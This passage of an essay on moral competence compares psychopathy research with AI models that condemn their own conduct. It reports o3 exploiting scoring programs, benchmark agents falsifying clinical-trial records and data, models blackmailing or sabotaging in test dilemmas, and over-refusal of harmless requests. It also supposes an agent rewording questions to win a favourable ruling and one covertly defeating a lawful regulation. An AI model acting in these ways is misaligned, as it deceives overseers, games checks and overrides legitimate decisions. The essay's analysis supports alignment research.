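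### Grasping reasons and acting on them

R. Jay Wallace argues in *Responsibility and the Moral Sentiments* (1994) that it is fair to hold a person responsible only if she can grasp and apply moral reasons and can also govern her behaviour by them. Someone with a compulsion to steal may know that stealing is wrong but be unable to govern her behaviour by that knowledge.

Susan Wolf's account in *Freedom Within Reason* (1990) also has two parts, the ability to recognise what is right and the ability to act accordingly. In an earlier essay, she imagined JoJo, the son of a sadistic dictator, who grows up admiring his father and later tortures people on a whim as his father did. Wolf doubts that JoJo is responsible, because his upbringing has left him unable to see that this is wrong. He might still predict his subjects' verdicts accurately. If he knew exactly which of his orders they considered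 monstrous, he could post extra guards when he gave those orders. He would then meet the classification criterion with respect to his subjects, but Wolf would say he lacks the ability to recognise what is right.

People don't always use these abilities. Suppose a human buyer at the retailer knows that the firm has to pay the supplier and is able to pay, but withholds the $6,000 to earn a bonus. She is normatively competent in Wallace's sense, which is why we can blame her. Wallace's definition therefore requires more than predicting verdicts correctly but less than accepting the rules, because someone who accepts a rule is disposed to follow it, and competence requires only the ability to do so.

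John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), distinguish *receptivity*, the capacity to recognise reasons, from *reactivity*, the capacity to choose and act on them. They require much more receptivity than reactivity. A responsible person has to recognise reasons, including some moral ones, in a regular pattern that others can understand. A buyer who sees that a debt of $6,000 is a reason to pay, for example, should see that a debt of $60,000 is one too. But she is reactive enough if there is just one possible situation in which she would have good reason to act differently and would do so for that reason. Fischer and Ravizza think that anyone who can respond to one such reason has a general capacity to respond to others. So if the buyer would have paid to save her job, she can't claim that she was unable to pay.

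Alfred Mele objected by describing a man who is so afraid of going outside that he misses his daughter's wedding, although he would run out if his house caught fire. The man can react to one reason for going outside, but it seems wrong to conclude from this that he could have gone to the wedding.

A low standard of reactivity makes sense in a theory of blame, which has to count people who knowingly do wrong as responsible. It would be a poor standard for AI agents, because the calculating agent would meet it by paying the supplier as soon as the chance of a complaint rises above 12 percent. In *I Know I Should*, the outline of a 2025 symposium on humans and AI, Leibo, Levine and colleagues set a higher standard. They describe competence with norms as sensing what one should do and caring "enough to do it".

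It is less clear whether the calculating agent is receptive to moral reasons at all. The agent knows that people call withholding the money wrong, but it may treat this only as a fact about people. Psychologists and philosophers have struggled with the same question about psychopaths.

### Hitting a waiter and wearing pyjamas

Psychopathy is a group of personality traits that includes superficial charm, dishonesty, a lack of empathy and guilt, and poor impulse control. In 1995, the psychologist James Blair tested ten psychopathic and ten other offenders in secure hospitals with a task designed for children. The task used stories in which a child either hits another child or breaks a classroom rule, for instance by talking. Blair asked whether each act was wrong, and whether it would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it.

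Levy (2013) reports in *Psychopaths and blame* that children as young as three say talking in class is fine if the teacher permits it, but hitting is not fine even with permission. Blair's psychopathic offenders tended to say that both were wrong whatever the teacher said. They also mentioned the victim's welfare less often when explaining why an act was wrong. *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, by Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, gives an adult version of the contrast, between a man who hits a waiter and one who wears pyjamas to the restaurant.

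These offenders classified the conduct correctly, since most people would call both wearing pyjamas to the restaurant and hitting the waiter wrong. But they did not seem to grasp that the two acts are wrong for different reasons, the first because of a convention and the second because it harms the waiter. A forecaster could miss this difference and still predict nearly every rebuke in the restaurant.

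Blair had expected the opposite mistake, that people who feel nothing for victims would treat hitting as just another breach of the rules, acceptable if a teacher allowed it. He suggested that his offenders were exaggerating their respect for rules because they wanted to be released. In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) gave 109 prisoners a list of acts and told them that exactly half would be wrong even if no rule forbade them. The prisoners therefore could not make a good impression by calling everything wrong. Their total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they sorted the list, though IQ and some individual components of psychopathy did. Aharoni and his co-authors concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

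### Understanding or only sorting

Levy thinks this change made it a different task. Blair had asked offenders for their own views, whereas Aharoni and his co-authors were in effect asking which acts most people consider wrong regardless of the rules. An anthropologist can answer that about a culture whose morality she rejects. The prisoners also knew how many acts belonged in each group, so someone who could only rank the acts by how angry they make people could do well by putting the top half in one group.

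In Levy's view, the prisoners who sorted well may have learned how others use the word "wrong" without believing that the acts are wrong. Knowledge requires belief, so such a prisoner would lack moral knowledge. This argument doesn't rely on the claim that moral judgement always brings motivation, which philosophers dispute in debates about the amoralist. Levy instead predicts that psychopaths would deny that some moral rules bind them if they were asked the right questions and had no reason to make a good impression.

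Levy's objection applies almost unchanged to the classification criterion, because the prisoners' task was to predict how a community classifies conduct. He accepts, though, that psychopaths know the rules, and says only that they don't understand wrongness where it depends on causing distress. Other philosophers point out that people can learn moral rules in other ways, for example as commands of God, so even a person without empathy might understand some of them.

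His prediction is also hard to test. Offenders have a reason to sound reformed when they are asked for their own views. Asking them to match a known answer removes that reason, but their responses then no longer show what they think themselves.

### Whether psychopaths know but don't care

Cima and colleagues gave 21 moral dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 men without convictions in the Netherlands. In seven dilemmas, a person could achieve a benefit by causing harm impersonally, for example by flipping a switch that diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one. In the other 14, he would have to cause the harm in person, for example by pushing a man in front of the trolley. All three groups said yes more often to impersonal harm, and their answers did not differ significantly. Yet a stress test that raised the other men's levels of cortisol, a stress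 hormone, had no significant effect on the psychopaths. Cima and colleagues concluded that psychopaths know what is right or wrong "but simply don't care".

With only 14 psychopaths, the study could easily have missed a real difference. In eight of the 11 dilemmas where personal harm would help other people, the psychopaths said yes more often than the men without convictions, by 20 to 40 percentage points in four of them. The dilemmas also have no agreed answer, so giving the usual one is weak evidence of knowing right from wrong. On a separate questionnaire about plainer matters, such as the importance of keeping promises and not stealing, the groups again scored much alike.

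In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013) asked 102 students whether causing harm for a greater benefit would be acceptable, a question about judgement, and whether they would do it, a question about choice. Students with more psychopathic traits were more willing to cause the harm but did not find it more acceptable. This supports the idea that judgement and choice can diverge, though the study measured both only by questionnaire.

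The researchers proposed that the psychopaths committed crimes because they "don't care", but did not measure whether they cared. The comparison with other offenders makes this explanation less convincing. Those offenders gave the same answers as the psychopaths, and 35 percent of them were held for murder, compared with 29 percent of the psychopaths. If they also knew right from wrong and committed serious crimes, something other than psychopathic indifference must be able to lead people to act against their moral judgment, such as anger, pressure or a failure to think.

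Later research found small differences in judgement too. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Psychopathy had a correlation of 0.16 with unusual answers to dilemmas, accounting for less than 3 percent of the variation in answers, and a correlation of 0.10 with unusual moral reasoning. In *Psychopathic traits predict moral judgements in five moral domains*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2021) tested 225 students and 219 detainees and found that psychopathic traits were more strongly related to how wrong people rated an act than to whether they called it wrong. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) found that psychopathic offenders judged accidental harm more leniently than other offenders did.

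Psychopathic traits may even affect how people predict their community's verdicts. *Beyond Trolleyology* (Gawronski and Ng, 2024) reviews research that compared people's own standards with their estimates of society's. People with more psychopathic traits gave less weight to moral norms, partly because their own standards differed and partly because they had a different idea of what society considers right.

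People with psychopathic traits classify most familiar acts the same way everyone else does, but they seem to find some wrongs less serious, especially when the seriousness depends on sympathy for a victim. The slogan "they know but don't care" is therefore too simple. The main point for the classification criterion is that they classify conduct far better than their behaviour would suggest.

### Models that condemn their own conduct

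Language models allow a more direct comparison, because researchers can have a model do something and then ask the same model to judge it. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI testing organisation METR, describes cases where OpenAI's o3 got high scores on programming tasks by exploiting the scoring program instead of solving the problem. After o3 had produced one plan to do this, METR asked it ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered no every time.

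The boat-racing system that circled its targets could not tell what its developers wanted, but o3 could, at least when asked. On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its exploits matched what users intended, so it did not simply admit to misconduct whenever it was questioned.

Telling o3 what the user wanted made little difference. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) lists reward hacking rates of 80 percent with the original instructions and 95 percent when the instructions asked o3 to use only methods the task's designer likely intended. Both rates come from a single task, which METR ran 20 times with each version of the instructions, so the increase from 16 to 19 runs could easily be chance. Across one large set of tasks, METR found reward hacking in only 0.7 percent of runs, but it was more than 43 times as common in a set where o3 could see the whole scoring program.

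*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) makes the comparison on a larger scale. It contains 40 workplace scenarios in which an agent can reach a target only by breaking an ethical, legal or safety rule. In one, an agent has to invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualify. Its instructions say to recruit only people who meet the medical criteria, but it can change the records. Some scenarios have deliberate gaps in enforcement, such as a check that confirms a safety log exists but not that its contents are true.

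In one version of each scenario, the agent is ordered to reach the target, and in the other it is told only how much depends on reaching it. Four AI models scored every run, and a run counted as a violation if their median score fell in the range for intentional violations. The researchers then looked at how each model, as a judge, had scored its own violations. The table gives results for five of the twelve models in the 2026 version of the benchmark.

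| Model | Runs with a violation | Violations the same model judged unethical |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | None to judge |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.2% | 14 of 17 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 28.8% | 14 of 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8% | 31 of 35 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.8% | 46 of 49 |

Together, the twelve models condemned 247 of their own 298 violations, or 83 percent. A model that condemned everything would score 100 percent, but condemning everything can't explain the larger models' results in the table. GPT-5.5, Gemini, Grok and Claude were also the four judges, and any two of them agreed on whether there was a violation in at least 86 percent of runs.

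Better judgement was not associated with better conduct. Grok recognised nearly all its violations and committed the most, while gpt-oss-20b recognised a far smaller share of its own and violated the rules less than half as often. Newer models did not reliably behave better either. GPT-5.1 broke rules in 6.3 percent of runs and GPT-5.5 in 21.2 percent, though Gemini's rate fell from 55.6 percent in version 3.0 to 43.8 percent in version 3.1. The best models of December 2026 are newer than any of these. The scenarios are also artificial, and no human checked the scores, so the percentages don't show how often agents break rules in real workplaces.

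### Why the judgement does not govern the conduct

One explanation is that the models lack any motivation to follow the verdict, as Cima and colleagues thought psychopaths do. That fits o3's indifference to being told what the user wanted, but it fits the workplace scenarios less well. The models manipulated data to pass a statistical check in 66.7 percent of runs when preparing a journal paper, but in 4.5 percent when preparing an application to renew a research grant, with almost the same data and tools. A model with no motivation to be honest would have had no reason to manipulate data so much less often in the second case, unless it thought it was more likely to be caught.

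Task pressure could also outweigh a motivation that the models do have. Eight of the twelve models broke the rules more often when they were ordered to reach the target than when they only knew that it mattered. But in 30 cases, a model broke the rules only when it had no such order. Li, Fung and colleagues suggest that an explicit order can make a model recognise a request it has learned to refuse. Anthropic (2026), which ran similar simulations on models such as Claude Opus 4.8, likewise separates harm that a user has requested from harm that a model causes in pursuit of its own motives. Pressure to obey could explain only the requested harm.

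The pressure on o3 to score highly was unusual because, as METR points out, the model receives no reward in these tests. METR suggests that o3 learned to exploit scoring programs in training and kept doing so. This makes o3 a poor example of Holmes's bad man, because it may have been repeating what was once rewarded without expecting any reward now.

A model may also fail to apply its judgement when it acts. In the clinical trial, one model changed the records of 25 patients who narrowly missed the criteria. It had described their results as probable "data entry errors", although nothing suggested that they were. It could have a general rule against falsifying records and still not apply it to something it called a correction. Similarly, an accountant who would never knowingly commit fraud may "tidy up" the figures before an audit and recognise what he has done only when a colleague asks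 about it.

Finally, the models may have made no judgement until someone asked for one. METR's question directed o3's attention to the user's intention, and the judges in the workplace study received a scale from safe conduct to intentional violations. In answering, a model may predict what people would say about such conduct, as Levy thinks the prisoners did. METR reports that o3 accurately described its exploits while carrying them out, which fits this explanation. Such openness would be strange if o3 had already judged that users would object and cared about their reaction.

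Interrupting the models would help separate these explanations. Just before a model changes the patients' records, researchers could ask whether the next step is acceptable and then let it continue. If it answers no and stops, it had probably either not judged the step before the question or not applied its judgement. If it answers no and carries on, it gave the judgement too little weight. A model might also stop because the question made it suspect that someone was watching. To check for this, the researchers could interrupt other runs with a neutral question, such as how many records remain, and see whether the model stops then too.

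### What a demand for acceptance would add

A model that condemns its own conduct afterwards may still fail the classification criterion. A model that falsifies records fails if the criterion requires it to adjust to the verdict, but it may pass if it only has to adjust to the likely sanction, because the scenarios were designed to let some violations go unnoticed. All of these violations would still add to its sanction regret.

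Acceptance is most clearly relevant if the models lack motivation. A model that treated the medical criteria as a standard for its own conduct would have a reason to leave the records alone, whether or not anyone checked them. But acceptance may not be enough under pressure, since a person can accept a rule and still break it when a lot is at stake. Li, Fung and colleagues recommend training agents to treat ethical and legal requirements as limits on the strategies they may consider, not as penalties to weigh against success. An agent can work this way without accepting any rules, as the constrained purchasing agent does.

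If a model judges conduct correctly but fails to apply that judgement when it acts, requiring it to accept the rules describes the fault without correcting it. Someone who never thinks of a rule while acting is hardly guided by it. But a person who sincerely accepts a rule can also overlook it, and a reminder or a check before each irreversible step may help her more than a stronger commitment would. The constrained agent needs the same help, because it is barred only from acts it has classified as wrongful.

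If the models make judgements only when prompted, requiring them to accept rules would at least rule out one kind of test. A developer could not show that a model accepts a rule by asking what it thinks of breaking it, because Grok would give good answers. Claude Opus 4.7 comes closer to showing Hart's signs of acceptance. It broke no rule in 80 runs, even where the checks were easy to fool, and it applied the same rules when judging other models. However, it criticised those models because the researchers had asked it to, and a constrained agent with an accurate classifier could have done equally well.

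## What alignment should require

A hospital that lets an AI agent keep its trial records may not care whether the agent accepts the rules or only has a built-in constraint and a good classifier, but it still has to decide what to require before it trusts the agent. It could require accurate predictions of verdicts and rely on penalties to make the agent comply. It could require the agent to behave as though it accepted the rules. Or it could require endorsement, so that the agent follows the rules because it judges them to be justified.

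### Prediction backed by penalties

A forecast is easy to check because the community eventually gives its verdict, and nobody has to settle what, if anything, goes on in the agent's mind. Developers don't have to choose the norms either, so the same purchasing agent can work in a trade that tolerates late payment and in one that doesn't. When a trade changes its rules, the agent needs new information but no new values. People already control a lot of conduct this way. Hardly anyone asks whether a haulage firm believes in weight limits on bridges, as long as inspections are frequent and overloading costs more than it saves.

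Penalties do little to prevent violations that nobody is likely to punish, such as withholding money from a supplier that is afraid to complain. An agent that cares only about the penalty may also try to change the verdict instead of its conduct. Suppose a retailers' association offers agents a service that predicts how a human jury would judge a planned action. The purchasing agent asks whether it may hold back $6,000 that a court has ordered the retailer to pay, and the answer is no. It asks again without mentioning the court, and then describes the supplier as a vendor with unresolved quality problems. If the tenth version gets a yes, the agent can show the favourable ruling to anyone who complains.

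An agent that predicted the service better would need fewer attempts. The association could punish misleading questions, but only those it noticed, so the agent would weigh that risk like any other. Hart's puzzled man has no reason to ask a misleading question, because the answer wouldn't tell him what to do.

Some agents may also be beyond the reach of sanctions. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) examine this problem in government. A human official who breaks the law risks prosecution and sometimes a suit for damages, though immunity rules often block such suits. An AI agent doing the same job faces no prison sentence. It has a reason to obey only if a violation could get its *principal*, the person or body it works for, into trouble, and the law often shields the state too. The most serious case is an elected leader who wants to become a dictator. At present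 he needs soldiers, police officers and civil servants to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. He would face less resistance if AI agents did their work and cared only about what happened to him.

Prediction and penalties may be enough where violations are easy to spot, the agent or its owner loses something when penalized, and neither can influence the verdict. Ordinary invoicing in an honest trade probably meets these conditions, but government work often does not.

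### Behaving as if the law were binding

O'Keefe and colleagues want AI agents in high-stakes settings to obey the law by design. They use the term *AI henchman* for an agent that is loyal to its principal but has no such commitment to the law. Like Holmes's bad man, a henchman obeys the law only when it predicts that a violation would hurt its principal more than it helps. On one reading of Holmes, the bad man breaks a contract and pays damages, while a "very bad man" breaks it and obstructs anyone who tries to collect. O'Keefe and colleagues think the henchman is closer to the very bad man.

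They model their alternative on Hart's internal point of view. They grant that people disagree about whether an AI system could really take that point of view, but argue that developers can build agents that act like someone who thinks the law imposes obligations, "regardless of their mental state (if any)". There will always be bad men in the world, but people design AI agents and can refuse to deploy the bad ones.

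They point out that the law already takes a similar approach to companies and governments. A director who deliberately makes a company break the law violates a duty to the company, and some criminal convictions disqualify people from government jobs. These rules keep lawbreakers out of powerful positions instead of only making them pay for the damage afterwards.

On Hart's account, acting as if one accepted a rule differs little from accepting it, because acceptance is a disposition and not a feeling. An agent would meet nearly everything in Hart's description if it would obey a court order even when nobody could find out, would object when a rival ignored one, and would admit that others could rightly criticise its own lapses. To say that such an agent only acts "as if" it accepted the rule is to doubt whether it is conscious, and Hart's definition doesn't mention consciousness.

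A follower of Hart could reply that accepting a rule means treating it as a reason, and that a machine could have all the right responses without treating anything as a reason. For example, using a table that lists the correct response to every possible situation would not involve accepting any rule, yet the table would be safe to rely on. But nobody can build such a table or test an agent in every situation, so how an agent arrives at its responses matters in practice as evidence of what it will do in untested situations.

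The agents that O'Keefe and colleagues propose fall short of acceptance more obviously. They must refuse illegal actions but need not hold anyone else to the law. The constrained purchasing agent could meet this standard if its constraint covered the right laws. For full acceptance, developers would also have to make the agent disposed to criticise others, for instance by objecting when a supplier ignores a judgment. Developers might reasonably hesitate, since an agent that misunderstands the law does more harm if it also acts against other people's supposed violations.

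The law currently imposes no duties on AI agents, so it is also unclear what following the law would require of them. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, admits that telling AIs to follow the law is a bit like telling cows to. One solution is to treat an agent's action as illegal whenever it would be illegal for a person. O'Keefe expects this to become difficult as agents do things that no person can do.

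Suppose two competing retailers use copies of the same model to set prices. Each copy can work out what the other will charge, so both raise their prices without exchanging a message. A court would struggle to decide whether this was an agreement by asking how it would judge two people who did the same thing, because no two people could do it. O'Keefe would rather have the law impose duties on AI agents directly, so that legislators can write rules for such cases.

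### Acting for the right reasons

An agent can predict a community's verdicts or accept its rules without asking whether the rules are any good. The philosopher Seth Lazar sets a higher standard in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*. He defines normative competence as the ability to recognise, understand and act on reasons, and he calls an agent aligned if it responds appropriately to the reasons that apply to it. A community's verdict may be one of those reasons, but a competent agent also recognises when a rule doesn't deserve to be followed.

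Lazar's main argument is that agents face far more kinds of situation than chatbots did, and no list of rules can cover them all. Adding an automated monitor doesn't remove the need for judgement, because the monitor then has to recognise which actions are wrong. Hadfield and colleagues also think rules leave gaps, but they want agents to fill them with the community's likely verdict. The two approaches give different results when the community has no settled view, or a bad one.

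Correct verdicts are not enough to establish that a model is competent in Lazar's sense. Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, separate moral performance from moral competence. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) summarises performance as producing acceptable outputs and competence as producing them for morally appropriate reasons. In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026), Haas and colleagues warn of a *facsimile problem*, in which a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it.

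They still want evaluators to look for competence, because it is "likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale". UAB, one co-author's university, quotes this passage and gives the example of a model that decides who receives an organ transplant. A hospital could not test the model on every combination of patients, but if doctors knew why it had ranked the test patients as it did, they could better predict how it would rank others.

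*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) graded the steps by which models reach a verdict: whether a model notices the morally relevant features of a case, weighs them sensibly, connects them to reasons, draws a coherent conclusion and realises when it needs more information. Lazar, one of the researchers, reports that human judges liked the models' analyses at least as much as those of human participants. The models compared less well with humans when the researchers buried the relevant facts in irrelevant detail. However, there were only twelve cases, and distractions made little difference in a later study with a thousand cases.

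Critics doubt that a language model can act for reasons in the full sense. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), current models lack moral competence if it requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others. Lazar's tests avoid part of this dispute, and they don't assume that moral dilemmas have objectively right answers. He asks whether a response is well reasoned and within a range that society finds acceptable. The community's views therefore still matter, since an agent that argued well for a conclusion nobody could accept would fail.

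### What developers write down

AI companies have begun to put reasons and values into the documents that guide their models. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement where their instructions don't address a situation. OpenAI also expects a good deal of deference from its models. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that care includes following relevant social and professional norms.

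Anthropic's counterpart is Claude's constitution, a statement of how Claude should act and why. Lazar thinks that when he compared the two companies' models in late 2025, Anthropic relied more on open-ended moral reasoning and OpenAI more on rules. The new Spec may not have changed this difference much. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers it philosophically similar to the old one and complains that many of its new examples have such obvious answers that a model would learn little from them about hard cases.

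*Full-Stack Alignment* raises a more basic objection to guiding models by written principles. Suppose a model is instructed to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. The model could supply them, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without giving the answers. The word "helpful" doesn't settle which is right. The paper recommends a more structured record of people's values, including why they hold them and how one value bears on another. A document that explains its principles partly provides this, as long as the model learns the explanations as well as the principles.

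### Training with reasons and training with cases

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explanations make a difference, using three fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent can reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. The table shows how often, on average, an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved after different kinds of extra training. A token is a word or a piece of one.

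| Extra training | Amount, in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Such examples with the model's values and ethics explained | 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of examples with explanations | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

The most interesting result came from training a model to give advice. In that training, the user faced the dilemma, and the model only discussed what the user should do. The model learned to behave better when it had to act for itself, with a small fraction of the data. It also did better on a broader assessment of misbehaviour than the models trained on cases resembling the test.

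Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96 percent of runs, but no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so in this test.

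These results are good evidence for training with reasons, but weaker evidence that the model came to endorse anything. The explanations were part of the model's replies to the user, and the researchers had switched off its private reasoning. A model could learn to produce admirable explanations together with admirable conduct without one causing the other.

The quality of the answers also mattered a great deal, and including some reasons is apparently not enough. In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 percent, even though Claude had written the earlier drafts under instructions to follow the constitution.

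Before the extra training, Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. An agent that refrains from sabotage because it considers sabotage wrong should refrain under any name, so Sonnet 4 had apparently learned part of its good conduct as a fact about how a character called Claude behaves.

In December 2026, seven months after this study, Lindsey, a member of the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, still wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". He reported that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who showed that some kinds of training generalize much better than others but did not show that any kind generalizes everywhere.

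Lazar found a similar limit in models' stated values. He and two colleagues had models choose between pairs of statements, and varied one statement in seven steps from less to more worth choosing. For example, a hospital might save ten patients, then twenty, then fifty. A coherent model should pick that statement more often at each step. The best models scored between 70 and 80 percent on this measure, and were more coherent on subjects close to their alignment training. Lazar suspects that a model's character gives way to something more chaotic on unfamiliar subjects, though he has not yet tested this. If he is right, a model's endorsement of rules is least dependable in new situations, where Lazar most wants agents to use their own judgement.

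### A town whose verdicts are unjust

Suppose the retailer opens a branch in a town where traders think it wrong to buy from firms owned by members of an ethnic minority. No law forbids such purchases, but shops that make them lose customers. The branch's purchasing agent predicts the town's verdicts perfectly. A minority-owned mill offers the best deal on flour, which would save the branch $4,000 a year. Buying from it openly would cost the branch $20,000 in lost business.

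An agent that cares only about sanctions turns the mill down. If it could buy the same flour through a middleman with a 5 percent chance of discovery, it would, because the expected cost would be only $1,000. It breaks the unjust norm under the same conditions as it would a just one. Better forecasting would only help it judge more accurately when discrimination is profitable.

Hadfield and colleagues would not want the agent to defer to this town, because they think a democratic order reflects the equal worth of all its members. But the agent can't tell from its forecasts that the custom is unjust, so either the agent or its designers have to judge the custom.

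An agent that behaves as if it accepted the custom does worse than the calculating one. It refuses the mill's flour even when nobody could find out, and it objects to the baker who buys some. If it instead accepts the law of the land, and that law forbids discrimination, it buys from the mill and puts up with the lost business. O'Keefe and colleagues want agents to obey core parts of constitutional and criminal law. In many countries that obedience would offer some protection against injustice by officials, but not where the law itself requires the discrimination.

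Endorsement helps most in that last case. An agent that asks what could justify the rule will find no justification it could give the mill's owners, so it has a reason not to take part, regardless of the law.

Current models do not reliably notice such things. In *Blind Refusal*, Lazar, Cameron Pattison and Lorenzo Manuali asked models to help users get around rules that were unjust, illegitimate or absurd, where helping would harm nobody. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate as in control cases where refusing was right. Grok often helped, even in the control cases. Claude and Gemini distinguished the cases better, but all the models refused too often to some extent.

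Lazar thinks that when companies train models to obey rules, the models also learn to insist that other people obey them. If he is right, training an agent to accept a community's rules could make it worse at recognising an unjust one, unless the training also covers rules that don't deserve to be followed.

### A norm that has just changed

Suppose that parliament bans the town's boycott from next Monday. On Monday morning most traders still shun the mill, and the first fines are months away. The calculating agent keeps boycotting the mill until it expects the fines to cost it more than losing customers would. It then stops at once, without persuasion, because it has no attachment to the custom.

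An agent that accepts the custom itself has to unlearn it when the law changes, while one that accepts whatever parliament validly enacts, as Hart's officials do, starts buying from the mill on Monday. Reformers need people who accept new laws this way, because a new law is often weakest at the beginning, when few people expect others to obey it. Hadfield and colleagues mention two such changes, the rules requiring people to wear seat belts and those requiring businesses to serve customers of all races. Developers who want an agent to accept rules should therefore base its acceptance on the institution that makes them, since an agent that accepts only the rules themselves will lag behind every reform.

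The endorsing agent already thought the boycott wrong, so it needed no reform. It can also recognise the ban as an improvement. *Full-Stack Alignment* makes this point about the abolition of slavery. A model that records only preferences treats abolition as a change in taste, and it can't represent the principle of universal dignity that makes the change progress. A forecaster could have predicted the year of abolition without having a view on whether it was good.

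But the endorsing agent can also resist legitimate change. Suppose parliament next requires large retailers to favour suppliers from poor regions if their prices are at most 10 percent higher than other suppliers' prices. Supporters expect the law to revive declining towns, and opponents call it unfair to better firms. Both sides have argued their case, and parliament can repeal the law if it fails.

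The agent has learned to choose suppliers without regard to who they are or where they come from. It bought from the mill because of that principle, which now counts against the new law. If the agent follows only the rules it endorses, it might write its orders so that no firm from a poor region can meet the specifications.

One human buyer who did this would make little difference. If most large retailers used the same few models, the same objection would arise in thousands of purchasing departments at once, and a law passed by an elected parliament would fail. This case shows why O'Keefe and colleagues consider it more legitimate to align AI with law than with values. An agent that accepts the law could think it foolish, tell the retailer so and still apply it, as a judge can apply an ordinance she disagrees with.

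Hadfield and colleagues say that, at a minimum, AI agents should not displace people's power to determine the norms, laws and values of their communities. They don't think of agents as citizens who express their own political views through everyday business decisions. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI has added a related safeguard to its Model Spec, a principle that models cooperate when people oversee, correct or stop them.

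### Leaving room to object

A rule that agents must never depart from a community's norms would protect the unjust town's norms as well as the new law. Hadfield and colleagues avoid this by allowing for deliberate contestation. They want agents to distinguish departures meant to challenge a norm from those caused by a fault in the agent. They also want agents to be able to tell their principals a norm's likely benefits and drawbacks.

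In the town, the agent could report that buying openly from the mill would leave the branch about $16,000 worse off, and that the custom behind this cost is unjust. The managers could then decide to buy the flour and defend the decision in public. People would still decide whether to challenge the custom, using the agent's forecast of what the challenge would cost.

The managers might be happy with the custom, however. An agent with no standard beyond its principal's wishes and the town's verdict would then carry out the discrimination efficiently. An agent that judges the custom could refuse to rank suppliers by ethnicity and say why. It would not need to buy the flour secretly through a middleman, which would take the decision away from the managers. If it refuses openly, they can still do the ranking themselves or argue with the agent.

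This gives endorsement a limited role. An agent would normally follow the rules of legitimate institutions whether or not it agreed with them, and would state any objections. It would refuse only to take part in serious wrongs. This fits the regional preference law, where the agent should object but comply, and the boycott, where it should refuse to take part.

The law and the boycott are hard to tell apart because both favour some suppliers over others for reasons unrelated to their flour. But the boycott treats a group of people as unfit to trade with and gives them no say, while the suppliers who lose out under the regional law took part in the debate and can campaign to repeal it. An agent that has learned only that ranking suppliers by origin is bad would miss this difference, and Lindsey's warning about poor generalisation suggests that some agents will.

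Developers could ask the public where to draw the line. *Full-Stack Alignment* describes a method in which people reflect on the values behind their choices, then judge whether following one value rather than another in a particular situation makes someone wiser. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 percent agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win. That is encouraging for a country with many views, but the townspeople might well endorse the boycott in a similar exercise.

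Mistakes are also easier to correct if refusal is the most an agent can do on its own judgement. An agent that wrongly refuses to apply the regional law delays the order until a human buyer places it. This safeguard works only if the retailer still employs someone who knows how to place the order.
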